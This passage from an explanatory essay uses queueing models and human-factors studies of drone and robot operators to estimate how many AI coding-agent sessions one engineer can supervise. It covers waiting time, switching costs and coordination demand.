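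The evidence for the effect of workload is stronger, because all 12 people did both the quiet session and the busy one. Unnoticed waiting was clearly longer in the busy session. It was also the largest component under every kind of support, so the finding that it exceeded waiting in the queue does not depend on one group of three. More training might reduce it. Mitchell and colleagues say their operators were not experts and that practice could change the results substantially, though they expected unnoticed waiting to remain the largest component.

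They also found a very strong negative correlation between unnoticed waiting and performance (−0.89), compared with −0.59 for queue waits and no significant correlation for interaction waits. The −0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because unnoticed waiting and performance were measured partly from the same events. A missed target lowered the score and also added 30 seconds of waiting by rule, and flying through a danger area counted against the operator in both measures.

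### Calculating the queue

An engineer can't use this experiment to find how long a coding session will wait, but can calculate the queue waits by assuming how much the running and reply times vary.

The calculation comes from factories, where one repairer looks after several machines. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) sets out the standard model. Each machine runs until it breaks down, the repairer fixes machines in the order they failed, and running and repair times both follow an exponential distribution. In the coding example, the sessions are the machines and the engineer is the repairer. Exponential times vary widely. If replies take 5 minutes on average, about 63% take less, but one in twenty takes more than 15 minutes.

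If three of an engineer's five sessions have already stopped, only two are left that could stop next. A model for customers arriving at a shop would not work here, because a shop can have any number of customers. The textbook *Quantitative Analysis for Management*, in its section *Finite Population Model*, uses a separate model for this situation because the rate of new arrivals depends on how many are already in the queue.

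Let N be the number of open sessions and r the average interaction time divided by the average running time, here 5 / 20 = 0.25. Suppose k sessions currently need the engineer, including the one being answered. The other N − k are running, and together they stop at a rate of (N − k) / 20 per minute. The engineer finishes replies at a rate of 1/5 per minute. Over a long period, the number needing attention must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back from k + 1 to k. If P(k) is the share of time in which k sessions need the engineer, this gives:

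P(k + 1) = (N − k) × r × P(k)

For three sessions, the state in which no session needs the engineer has a weight of 1. The weights for one, two and three sessions needing the engineer are 3 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 1 × 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094. The four weights add up to 2.219, so the engineer is free for 1 / 2.219 of the time, or 45%, and busy for the other 55%.

That 55% is the engineer's utilization, the share of working time the person spends occupied with the supervised systems. Every 5 minutes of replying starts a run that lasts 20 minutes on average, so the average number of sessions running is 0.55 × 20 / 5, or 2.2.

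The average wait follows from the rate of replies. With five sessions open, the engineer is busy 80% of the time and sends 0.16 replies a minute, so each session gets a reply every 31.2 minutes on average. The agent runs for 20 of those minutes and the engineer spends 5 on the reply, so the session waits for the remaining 6.2.

| Sessions open | Utilization | Running on average | Waiting in the queue on average | Average queue wait per turn | Replies per hour |
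|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 min | 6.6 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 min | 8.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 min | 9.6 |
| 6 | 88% | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.0 min | 10.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 16.3 min | 11.6 |

With the perfect timetable, five sessions kept four agents running and none waiting. The averages here are the same, but variation alone means that, on average, only 3.2 agents are running and one session is waiting. The engineer is also idle for a fifth of the time, when all five agents are running.

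Even with eight sessions, fewer than four agents are running on average. Going from five sessions to eight adds only 0.7 of a running agent and raises the average wait from 6 minutes to 16. Each extra session adds less than the one before, but there is no sharp ceiling. With four sessions, the engineer's utilization is just below 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators' performance declined significantly above that level.

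More regular times would bring the results closer to the timetable. Occasional very long replies, such as an hour spent on one hard design question, would make the queue worse than the table shows. An engineer with a log can check how much the reply times vary around their average to see which case is more realistic.

The table also shows that, when applied to queue waits, the corrected fan-out formula gives a lower ceiling the more sessions the engineer has open while measuring. The ceiling is 20 / (5 + 2.3) + 1, or 3.7, with three sessions open, 3.2 with four and 2.8 with five. Cummings and Mitchell always used four drones, so their experiment did not reveal this problem. The formula is also too strict. An engineer with five sessions open would conclude that the limit was below three, although going from three sessions to five raises replies from 6.6 to 9.6 an hour.

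Later work on drones replaced the averages with a simulation. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that neglect time and interaction time leave out too much of how a vehicle behaves. They simulate the team from recorded data on how a vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, how long the operator takes to move to another vehicle, and which one the operator chooses. The simulation can therefore include operators who don't serve vehicles in the order they stopped. An engineer might also answer questions out of order when one takes ten seconds and another takes half an hour. The simulation requires far more data than four averages from a log, particularly for larger teams, because their vehicles can be in many more combinations of conditions.

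### Questions the engineer has not noticed

The table covers only queue waits. Its figures hold only if the engineer turns to a stopped session as soon as they are free, which the drone operators often failed to do.

When a coding agent waits unnoticed, it is usually because the engineer hasn't seen its question. Suppose an agent stops at 10:20 to ask whether it may change the format of a stored record. The question is in a window behind the editor, so the engineer thinks the agent is still working and reads documentation until 11:00. The session has lost 40 minutes, enough for more than one and a half rounds of running and replying. Developers described stalls of this kind to Long and colleagues.

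The repairer model can include this delay. Suppose the engineer takes an average of 10 minutes to notice that an agent has stopped, however busy they are. Each session then spends 30 minutes per round away from the queue instead of 20, and the agent works for only 20 of them. With five sessions open, the average number running falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and the engineer sends 7.7 replies an hour instead of 9.6. With four sessions and no delay in noticing, the engineer would send more, 8.3 an hour.

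The engineer's utilization also falls, from 80% to 64%, because fewer sessions get a reply. Someone who looked only at their own spare time would conclude that they could manage a sixth session. In the model, a sixth would raise the number of sessions running from 2.6 to 2.9, if it didn't make the others harder to keep track of. Noticing immediately when any of the existing five is waiting would raise it to 3.2.

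The harm from a wait depends on what else is waiting for the work. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure this harm for drones, but they point out that a wait does none until the drone's spare time runs out, after which the drone may miss its target. A coding task seldom has a deadline measured in seconds. A stopped agent does no damage, and the engineer can usually answer its question late and get the same code. The loss is mainly time, unless another session or a colleague needs the result.

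An agent that keeps working after misunderstanding its task can waste more than one that stops and waits. Mitchell and colleagues counted a drone as waiting when it was carrying out the wrong actions, since it needed the operator just as much as one that was circling. A session log, however, records an agent's mistaken work as ordinary running time. When the engineer notices the mistake, they have lost that time and may also have to discard the code.

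For agents that do stop, roughly the rule that Mitchell and colleagues used can separate the two kinds of wait in the log. If an agent asked a question at 10:20 and the engineer was replying to other sessions until opening that one at 10:23, the 3 minutes were a queue wait. If the engineer was in no other session then, the wait was probably unnoticed, although they may have seen the question but been in a meeting. A sound or a banner when an agent stops can shorten unnoticed waits but not queue waits, which get shorter only if the engineer replies faster, the agents run longer between questions or fewer sessions are open.

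## Adding the costs of switching and of overlapping work

The calculations so far allow 5 minutes for every reply, whether the engineer has two sessions open or six. They also leave out any work that answering one session creates in another. Both simplifications make the ceiling too high. An engineer who returns to a session after half an hour first has to remember what it was doing, and two agents working on the same project may produce changes that conflict.

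### Four parts of interaction time

Each of the four parts into which Olsen and Wood divide interaction time has a counterpart in coding.

| Part | With several robots | With several coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and selection | Reviewing all the robots and choosing which to help next | Looking through the sessions and choosing one to open |
| Context switching | Recalling that robot's goal and its problem | Rereading the task and the agent's last messages |
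| Problem solving | Working out a way around the obstacle | Deciding how the feature should behave |
| Command expression | Dragging the robot's marker | Typing the reply |

Ordinary desktop software mostly involves only the last two. So does a single coding session that the engineer never leaves.

The evidence that the first two parts grow with the number of robots is indirect. When Olsen and Wood made the bounce robots faster, the average number of active robots dropped from over four to under two, and interaction effort fell by more than a quarter. They take this as a sign that people had fewer robots to monitor and fewer situations to recall. If the same proportions held for code, an engineer who spends 5 minutes on each reply with one or two agents running would spend about 7 with four or five.

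Their other races fit this explanation less well. In the easier maze, the plan robots had by far the highest fan-out and the lowest interaction effort. Olsen and Wood note that a smarter robot leaves the person less to solve. Less effort on problem solving may therefore have hidden more effort on monitoring and recall. Interaction effort is a single number, so it can't show which part changed.

Cummings and Mitchell had the same difficulty in their experiment with four drones. They use the term cognitive reorientation for the time an operator needs to regain a correct picture of a drone's situation after noticing a problem. They knew when an operator had turned to a drone, but not when the operator had finished reorienting and started deciding, because nothing on the screen changed at that moment. They suggest that a physiological measure or a more carefully designed scenario might separate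 the two, and say it is unclear how much reorientation adds to the total.

A session log has this gap too. If the engineer opens a session at 10:23 and replies at 10:28, the 5 minutes include any time spent rereading. If that figure came from a log of several sessions, it already includes switching time, and adding it again would count it twice. Switching time needs to be added only if the 5 minutes came from working with one session at a time, as the examples below assume.

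### Switches that cost less than a second

Psychologists have measured switching directly, but mostly between very small tasks. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people a letter and a digit together. Participants classified either the letter as a consonant or vowel, or the digit as odd or even, and switched tasks every second trial. The first response after a switch was slower, typically by around a fifth of a second in experiments of this kind. Extra time to prepare shortened the delay, but some of it remained even when people had 1.2 seconds.

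Those participants had only a simple rule to recall. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of Recovery from Task Interruption*, used data from over 13,000 interruptions to study people returning to a more complex computer task. Their responses were slow at first and sped up over about the first ten, or roughly 15 seconds. Altmann and Trafton attribute this to people retrieving the context piece by piece, with each piece helping them recall the next.

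Neither delay would change the number of sessions much. Even adding 15 seconds to a 5-minute reply lowers the maximum only from 5 sessions to 4.8, and a fifth of a second makes almost no difference. A large effect would have to come from how much the engineer must reconstruct, and there is much more to reconstruct for a half-finished software change than for a letter and a digit.

### Switching between robots

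*Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010) is closer to the engineer's situation. Participants supervised four or eight partly autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. They were faster when they repeated the same kind of action than when they chose to switch to another. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated.

The second result is that more automation can both raise and lower the ceiling. It usually lets a machine run longer before it needs attention, which raises the ceiling. But if the person has followed less of what happened in the meantime, returning to the machine may take longer, which lowers the ceiling. An engineer who upgrades to a more autonomous agent should therefore remeasure both the reply time and the running time.

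The number of robots, however, did not affect the time lost to each switch. This is weak evidence against Olsen and Wood's suggestion that context switching grows with the number of robots, because the participants were switching between kinds of action, which is not quite the same as switching between robots. A fixed time per switch is still a reasonable starting assumption. Total switching time still increases with the number of sessions, because the engineer makes more switches.

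Who decides when to switch may also matter. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people search a simulated building for victims with eight robots that sometimes broke down. In one condition, a panel listed every robot in trouble and the operator chose which to help. In another, the panel showed only the robot that had been in trouble longest, and the next appeared after the operator had dealt with it.

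Operators with the single alarm fixed fewer robots than those with the full list, 15.7 on average against 17.8, even though they didn't have to choose from a list. They also reported more victims who weren't there, and took longer to mark a victim on the map after selecting the robot that had found one. These results suggest that directing people's attention has a cost. But the operators with the single alarm missed fewer victims, 11 compared with 15, perhaps because they spent less time monitoring the robots' condition. They were also less frustrated.

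Lewis and colleagues suggest that a forced switch may hurt performance more than a chosen one, or that the operators may have disagreed with the order and ignored it. They did not test which explanation was right. In their third condition, which showed the quickest repair first, performance was closer to that with the full list. They suggest that this order helped partly because it put similar repairs next to each other, so operators could reuse the same procedure.

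This is mild evidence that an engineer would do better with a screen that lists all the waiting agents than with one that shows a single question at a time. It also suggests answering related questions together, such as two about the database, even if an unrelated question arrived between them.

### Programmers returning to code

Studies of programmers give longer times, but they measure something broader. *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2011) analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions by 86 programmers. The programmers made their first edit within a minute of returning to the work in only about one case in ten. Most first looked through other parts of the code.

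Some of that time was presumably spent on reading the programmer needed to do anyway. An engineer answering an agent's question may also need less context than someone about to edit the code by hand. But the agent has changed the code in the meantime, so the engineer has to learn what changed as well as remember the earlier code. I think a few minutes is plausible, though no study described here measured this time for coding agents.

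Switching can also reduce output over a whole day. In *The Sky Is Not the Limit* (2016), Vasilescu and colleagues examined the records of developers who contributed to several projects on GitHub. Developers with many projects were more productive if they focused on a few each day. Among those who switched often within a day, productivity fell as the number of projects grew. The researchers did not assign anyone to switch more or less, so other differences between developers or days may explain part of the result. The study also can't provide a number of minutes for the formula.

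### Where "23 minutes to refocus" comes from

In a 2006 interview with Gallup, Gloria Mark, who studies attention at work, said that people who resumed interrupted work on the same day did so after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), by Mark, González and Harris, reports a similar average of about 25 minutes from observations of 24 office workers. Articles about productivity often misquote Mark's 23-minute figure as the time it takes to refocus after an interruption.

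This is the time between leaving a piece of work and going back to it. People typically worked on about two other things in between. If a developer leaves a bug fix at 10:00, answers a colleague, writes a report and opens the bug fix again at 10:25, the measurement is 25 minutes, even if the developer then takes only 30 seconds to remember the bug.

When an engineer runs several sessions, the figure resembles the time between two visits to the same session, and the engineer spends most of that time on the other sessions. Using the figure as a switching cost would count that work as lost time. The ceiling in the example would fall to 20 / (5 + 23) + 1, or 1.7, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that a second session was hardly worth opening.

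*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), another paper by Mark and colleagues that people cite for the number, measured how long people took to answer a set of emails with and without interruptions. The interrupted participants finished sooner but reported more stress and frustration. Interruptions can evidently strain people in ways that completion times don't show.

### Putting a switching cost into the formula

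The switching cost belongs in the denominator, because it uses up the engineer's attention on every visit:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + switching cost) + 1

With 20 minutes of running time, 5 minutes of attention and a switching cost of 3 minutes, the ceiling is 20 / 8 + 1, or 3.5. The 3 minutes are an assumption. The ceiling is sensitive to it once the cost reaches minutes:

| Switching cost per visit | Ceiling on open sessions |
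|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 5.0 |
| 15 seconds | 4.8 |
| 1 minute | 4.3 |
| 3 minutes | 3.5 |
| 10 minutes | 2.3 |

A fixed switching time per visit lowers the ceiling most when visits are short and frequent. If switching takes no time, an engineer can supervise at most 5 agents that each run for 40 minutes and then need 10 minutes of attention. Adding 3 minutes of switching per visit lowers that ceiling to 4.1. For agents that run for 10 minutes and need 2.5, the same 3 minutes lowers it from 5 to 2.8. Asking an agent to collect its questions and stop once can therefore save more than typing time, because the engineer switches less often.

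Switching time also makes the queue longer. In the repairer model from the previous section, five sessions without switching time kept the engineer busy 80% of the time and produced 9.6 replies an hour. If every reply takes 3 minutes longer, the engineer is busy 93% of the time but sends only 7.0 replies an hour, barely more than three sessions would produce without switching time. The engineer spends more than a third of the working day getting back into sessions. Utilization counts both this time and useful work, so the engineer may feel fully productive.

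Switching takes up the engineer's attention, unlike a queue wait, so a correction for it doesn't have the weakness of the waiting-time correction. Adding both corrections to one formula is safe only if the log separates waiting from switching. Time before the engineer opens a session is waiting, and time spent rereading after opening it is switching.

### When one session creates work in another

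Many coding tasks lack the independence that the fan-out formula of Crandall and colleagues assumes.

Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort tasks by how the operator's work grows as robots are added. They borrow the notation that computer scientists use for how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. With n robots, they distinguish:

- O(1), or constant demand. The operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves. Ten robots take no more commands than two.
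- O(n), or demand proportional to the number of robots. The operator sets a separate route for each one.
- O(>n), or demand that grows faster than the number of robots. The operator must time the routes against one another, as in a synchronised attack.

The last kind grows so quickly because each command creates the need for another. For example, if two robots are pushing a box and one pushes its corner too far, the operator has to move the other to straighten the box, and then the first needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis expect tasks like this to be extremely difficult even with few robots. Their graph of the three kinds of demand is hypothetical, so an engineer can't take usable numbers from it.

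All three kinds occur in coding. An engineer who adds a rule to a shared instruction file, such as which logging library to use, gives one command however many agents read it. Unrelated bugs in separate parts of a program create demand in proportion to their number. Demand can grow faster than that when sessions edit the same files or need each other's output, because the engineer must also consider how the pieces fit together.

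Three sessions form 3 pairs, four form 6, and five form 10. Suppose that in each round the engineer spends 5 minutes on every session and another 2 minutes on every pair, checking that their work is still compatible. Three sessions then take 15 + 6 = 21 minutes, which fits into the 25-minute round of running and replying, but four take 20 + 12 = 32 minutes, so the limit drops from five sessions to three. This example is pessimistic, because in most projects only some pairs overlap. But with these numbers, a fourth session that overlaps with the other three adds 11 minutes to the round instead of 5.

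### Measuring coordination demand

Robotics researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect-time model to robots that depend on each other. They divide a robot's neglect time into occupied time, which the person spends on other robots to keep them in step with this one, and free time, which is available for anything else. Coordination demand is the occupied share:

coordination demand = occupied time / neglect time

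It is 0 if the robot works independently and 1 if coordinating the other robots with it takes up all the time the person could have left it alone.

Suppose session A changes the format in which a server sends customer data, and session B builds the page that displays it. A runs for 20 minutes between replies, and the engineer spends 8 of those minutes adjusting B's instructions to match. A's coordination demand is 8 / 20, or 0.4. In the original example, the engineer had time for B and three other sessions while A ran. Now the remaining 12 minutes are enough for only two others.

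To test the measure, the Pittsburgh researchers had 14 people push a simulated box with two robots. When people steered both robots directly, none could do any of a second task, and coordination demand was 1. When they could send the robots to points on a map, they had some free time. Demand was higher with two different models of robot than with two identical ones, because unequal pushes turned the box and people had to correct it more.

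They then tried looser cooperation with 19 people. Three robots mapped a building and three others carried cameras, and an operator could mark a victim only in an area that a mapping robot had covered. When each mapping robot automatically followed a camera robot, the coordination demand of the camera robots fell sharply, but the operators found only slightly more victims. Across participants, the researchers did not find the relationship they expected between coordination demand and victims found. The researchers thought the choice of where to search mattered more. Low coordination demand shows that an engineer has time to spare, but it is little evidence of whether the sessions are working on the right things.

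An agent can also do well by its own measure without helping the joint task. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) had 11 people each manage three robots in a game of tag. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same moment to catch it. More autonomy tended to help the team keep at least one robot near an opponent, but good individual performance did not always produce good team performance. Similarly, two coding agents can each pass their own tests but produce a server and a web page that use incompatible data.

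### When separate branches only postpone the cost

Coding agents on separate branches can work independently until someone merges their changes, whereas two robots pushing a box have to stay coordinated throughout. How much of the engineer's attention this saves depends on how the tasks overlap.

If one agent fixes the login page and another changes the monthly report, and the two tasks share no code, the branches may merge without any help. In that case, separating the tasks has removed the interference, and the formula for independent agents is a fair description.

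If two agents change the same lines of a file, Git can't merge the changes automatically and reports a conflict. The engineer or another agent then has to decide what the combined code should do. An agent can often write the combined version, but if one branch makes a field required and the other makes it optional, a person who knows what the product is for usually has to choose.

Other conflicts don't show up in Git. Suppose one agent renames a function and updates every call to it, while another agent adds a call under the old name in a different file. Git merges the two changes because they are in different places, and the program breaks. A compiler or a test may catch this error. It is harder to catch the error when one branch starts storing prices in cents and a parallel branch still reads them as dollars, because the branches merge cleanly and the program runs but produces wrong totals.

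In these cases, working on separate branches only postpones the coordination, and the delay can add work. If the engineer notices after 10 minutes that two agents have chosen different formats, one short message can settle it. After two hours, each agent may have built several more features on its own format. When five such branches are ready, the first merges without trouble, the second has to fit with one other, and so on up to the fifth, which has to fit with four. That makes 10 pairs that have to fit together, the same number as before.

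The engineer can avoid this by running dependent tasks one after the other, but then fewer sessions are open at once. Another option is to write down the format of the customer data before starting A and B. Both agents can then work from it, and that one decision replaces much of the 8 minutes of adjustment in every round. This works only to the extent that the engineer can foresee what the agents will need to share.

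Merge work is easy to leave out of the estimate because it usually happens after the agents have stopped, and a log of prompts and replies may not record it. The estimate can include it by dividing the merge time among the session's replies. If a session takes four replies to finish its task and the engineer then spends 12 minutes reconciling its branch with the others, merging adds 3 minutes per reply. With the 3 minutes for switching, each visit takes 11 minutes of attention instead of 5, so the ceiling is 20 / 11 + 1, or 2.8 sessions.

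## Checking the formulas against experiments with vehicle operators

One way to check these ceilings is to give operators more vehicles until their performance drops. Cummings and Mitchell report that in simulations, one operator has controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. These ranges are too wide to use as a limit without knowing why some operators could manage 12 aircraft and others only 1.

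### What the 2007 review compared

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues list the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in each of nine simulated experimental setups. They also estimate how much of the navigation and the mission the computer handled.

Operators can manage more vehicles when navigation is more automated. Operators who set the routes themselves, or could approve or veto them, managed at most 1 to 5 drones, depending on the study. When the vehicles navigated with no human involvement, the maximum was 8 in one study and 12 in another. Air traffic controllers don't fit this pattern, since they handled 11 aircraft under management by exception, but they only have to keep the aircraft safely routed and have no mission to manage.

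The effect of automating the mission is less clear. With management by consent in the mission loop, operators managed 2, 4, 4 and 12 vehicles in four different arrangements. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues associate the jump to 8 or more vehicles with management by exception in either loop. But the operators with 12 vehicles still had to approve mission decisions, while navigation was fully automatic, so automating navigation seems to explain the jump better.

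Nine arrangements are too few to settle this, and the reviewers estimated the levels of automation afterwards, from studies done for other purposes. Most of the studies also relied on experts to judge whether an operator was doing acceptably, so "effective" may mean something different in each. The vehicles also differed, and the two highest drone figures come from missiles and similar one-way weapons, which fly fast and leave an operator little time or fuel to do more than choose a goal. In the study that gave the figure of 8, Lewis and colleagues assumed that the weapons could detect targets and decide among themselves which of them should attack. No operational weapon could do this yet.

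### Where performance fell

Some of the maximums are just the highest number tested. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people find targets with one, two or four simulated drones, so the review lists four, but the experiment can't show that a fifth would be too many. It does show that the number depends on how reliable the decision aid is. Operators did worse with a less reliable aid, partly because they trusted it less, and the effect was stronger with more drones.

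Dixon, Wickens and Chang tested operators who handled both navigation and sensors for one or two small reconnaissance drones. Sound alerts helped only with the tasks they announced. An autopilot helped with other tasks too, because it freed the operator's attention. The researchers suggested that one person could fully control two drones with reliable automation, but performance still declined when the workload rose, even with perfectly reliable automation.

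Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators redirected them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situation awareness. The experiment tested loads above the operators' limit, which places that limit somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles.

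Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots*, also tested enough robots to see a decline. Their participants searched a simulated disaster site for victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. One group did the whole job, directing the robots' paths and controlling their cameras. Another only explored, trying to cover as much area as possible. A third only looked for victims, using cameras on robots that followed preset paths similar to those in the other conditions.

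Wang and colleagues found that when people did the whole job, both exploring with the robots and identifying victims, performance improved from 4 robots to 8 and got worse from 8 to 12. The gain from each added robot shrank well before total performance fell, and workload kept rising. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, from results with the two tasks split, that exploration was the limiting part. They recommended automating the robots' navigation and leaving people to identify victims, which agrees with the pattern in the 2007 review.

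*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports how 12 people performed with 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from an unfamiliar maze before it "blew up". The person chose an object, and the robot planned its own route there. The person then found a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying the object on video, and sent the robot to an exit. Participants gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still in the maze at the end.

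People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, and then the number of objects levelled off. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, but this understates the difference because the larger teams fetched objects from deeper in the maze.

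Slower interactions don't seem to have caused the limit. The average interaction was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, which is some evidence against Olsen and Wood's suggestion that each interaction takes longer in a larger team. But people got worse at choosing which robot to attend to. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate the best choice at each moment, and people made that choice less often as the team grew.

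| Study | What the person did | What was automatic | Numbers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Navigated drones and worked their sensors | Stable flight, plus an autopilot or sound alerts in some conditions | 1 or 2 | 1 without help, 2 with it |
| Ruff and colleagues | Found targets with drones | Flight, with plans for the person to approve or veto | 1, 2 or 4 | 4, the most they tried |
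| Cummings and Guerlain | Redirected missiles to new targets | Flight and navigation | 8, 12 or 16 | Worse at 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | Directed search robots and their cameras | Little of the path planning or search | 4, 8 or 12 | Better from 4 to 8, worse from 8 to 12 |
| Crandall and Cummings | Chose objects, identified them and sent robots out | Route planning | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Best between 4 and 6 |

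### How well the formulas predicted the best team size

The maze experiment is the most direct test of the fan-out formulas, because Crandall and Cummings knew the best team size, between four and six robots, and could calculate what each formula predicted. They repeated the calculation with measurements from each team size. A good formula should give between four and six whether the measurements come from people with two robots or eight.

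Olsen and Wood's measure is the average number of active robots. It rose with the size of the team and was about four when people had eight robots. The measure applies only when people have as many robots as they want, because someone with only two can never have four active.

The formula that divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one had the same problem. Its predictions rose almost linearly with team size and were between four and six only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. The formula is supposed to give an ideal upper bound, but people could exceed it: measurements from teams of two gave a limit of under three, although the same people did better with four.

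With waiting time added to the denominator, the formula gave nearly the same estimate for every team size, but it was too low. The correction was too strict, as the queue calculation for coding sessions had suggested. Crandall and Cummings take the consistency across team sizes as a sign that a good prediction needs some measure of how people divide their attention.

The fourth method also takes into account how well a robot performs with and without the operator's attention. It predicted a best team size of three from data on teams of two, four and eight robots, and a best size of five from data on teams of six.

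So even with the waiting-time correction, an engineer still needs to open more sessions and measure whether output keeps rising. Crandall and Cummings also tried a simulation that included people's choice of robot. It predicted the number of objects collected fairly well for the team size they had measured, but less accurately for very different sizes, especially when they had measured people with only two robots.

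### Utilization above 70%

The missile experiment is also a main source for the idea that performance falls when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. Cummings and Guerlain found that this threshold predicted a significant decline, and suggested that it might apply to other supervisory jobs and help decide how many staff they need. They compared their result with air traffic control, where controllers handling 17 aircraft do worse than those handling 10 or 11.

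The queue calculation for coding sessions has no threshold at 70% utilization. A fifth session raises the engineer's utilization from 69% to 80% and still increases the number of replies. If people do worse above 70%, the reason must be something the calculation leaves out.

One possible reason is deadlines, which coding agents seldom face. A missile keeps flying while it waits for the operator, so a one-minute delay can put a target out of reach.

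A busy person may also become slower to notice things. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 people in which vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator's utilization was high. These waits came from inefficient attention, not simply from queueing. A simulation that included the link between utilization and these waits reproduced the results more accurately than one that left it out.

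This would make an extra session more harmful than the queue table suggests. If a fifth session made the engineer 10 minutes slower to notice stopped agents, the engineer would send fewer replies than with four sessions, even though the agents had not changed.

The 70% figure is therefore a useful warning sign, but not a fixed limit for code. It comes from urgent tasks in a simulator, where deadlines may have caused part of the decline. Only the slower noticing is likely to affect an engineer with no deadlines.

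A person may also be able to handle more vehicles than is best. The 2007 review describes a model of a mission to suppress air defences that adds up the cost of fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. The model predicted that total cost would be lowest with two to four combat drones per operator, although performance would not become significantly worse until there were more than about five.

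### Too little to do

In the maze experiment, people with two robots often micromanaged them, changing their goals and routes when the robots appeared to behave erratically. People with more robots thought more about overall strategy and less about each robot's movements. This difference is a large part of why measured neglect time was so much shorter in small teams.

An experiment at MIT studied how people coped with a long mission that gave them little to do. They supervised a network of unmanned vehicles that searched for, tracked and destroyed targets with the help of an automated planner. Performance did not necessarily suffer. The researchers varied how much work the mission required, but people tended towards a similar level of total utilization, well above the required level.

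An engineer's utilization could be misleading in the same way. Someone who reads every line of output from two sessions as it appears may be busy for most of the day, even if the sessions need less attention than that and the engineer could handle a third.

Software can create extra work too. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested an automated planner that revised its plans at three different rates. More frequent revisions could raise the operator's workload and make the system perform worse. The planner could calculate a new schedule far faster than a person could decide whether it was an improvement.

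A bored operator can still be useful. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues found that a person guiding the planner improved performance by up to 50%. The planner assigned vehicles to tasks, calculated their routes and scheduled refuelling, and could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in under a second.

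However, the planner could look only a few waypoints ahead, because the amount of calculation grew exponentially with the length of the path. Without human help, it could keep vehicles searching nearby and leave distant areas unexplored. The operator could see this on the map and order a search of those areas. The operator also decided which tasks belonged in the plan and had to confirm that a target was hostile before a drone could fire. Human help made no significant difference on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

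### Swarms and commercial fleets

Much higher ratios usually mean that the person no longer deals with vehicles one at a time. Adams and colleagues report that one person supervised a swarm of over 100 vehicles in field trials for OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Giving each of 100 vehicles 15 seconds of attention would take 25 minutes, so nobody could direct such a swarm by steering its members in turn. The commander has to give orders to groups and let software determine what each vehicle does.

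In Sycara and Lewis's terms, this is closer to constant demand than to demand proportional to the number of vehicles. The number of separate orders the commander has to track would be a better measure of the workload than the size of the force, which is 100. The coding equivalent is one session with many subagents.

Remote supervision of cars involves much smaller numbers. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz asked whether one operator could control several semi-autonomous vehicles, and analyzed how long an intervention takes and how long the operator needs to acquire situation awareness. More recently, researchers at Coventry University concluded that one remote supervisor in a busy setting, such as a city, could look after five self-driving vehicles at once efficiently and without being overwhelmed.

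A robotaxi company can report a far higher ratio if its remote staff respond only to help requests. Suppose a car runs for 120 minutes between requests and each request takes 2 minutes to answer. The fan-out formula gives a maximum of 120 / 2 + 1, or 61 cars per person. If the cars needed help every 20 minutes, the maximum would be 11. If someone had to watch each car continuously, the neglect time would be zero and the maximum would be one.

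Remote staff can also share requests, so two cars that need help at the same moment can both get it. An engineer who is the only one familiar with five sessions has to handle their requests one at a time. Dividing a company's cars by its staff therefore doesn't give the number that one person could supervise alone. The ratio also depends on whether the company counts every car it owns or only those on the road, and every employee or only those on shift.

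Delivery drones raise the same difficulty. Someone who only responds to faults can supervise far more drones than someone who checks every landing site. A ratio of staff to vehicles is informative only if we also know what the staff must do, how often and how quickly.

### Changing the task for experienced operators

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, come closest to holding the person constant while changing the work. To study how many drones one person could supervise, they tested the same five operators each time, each with four to seven years of experience with military drones.

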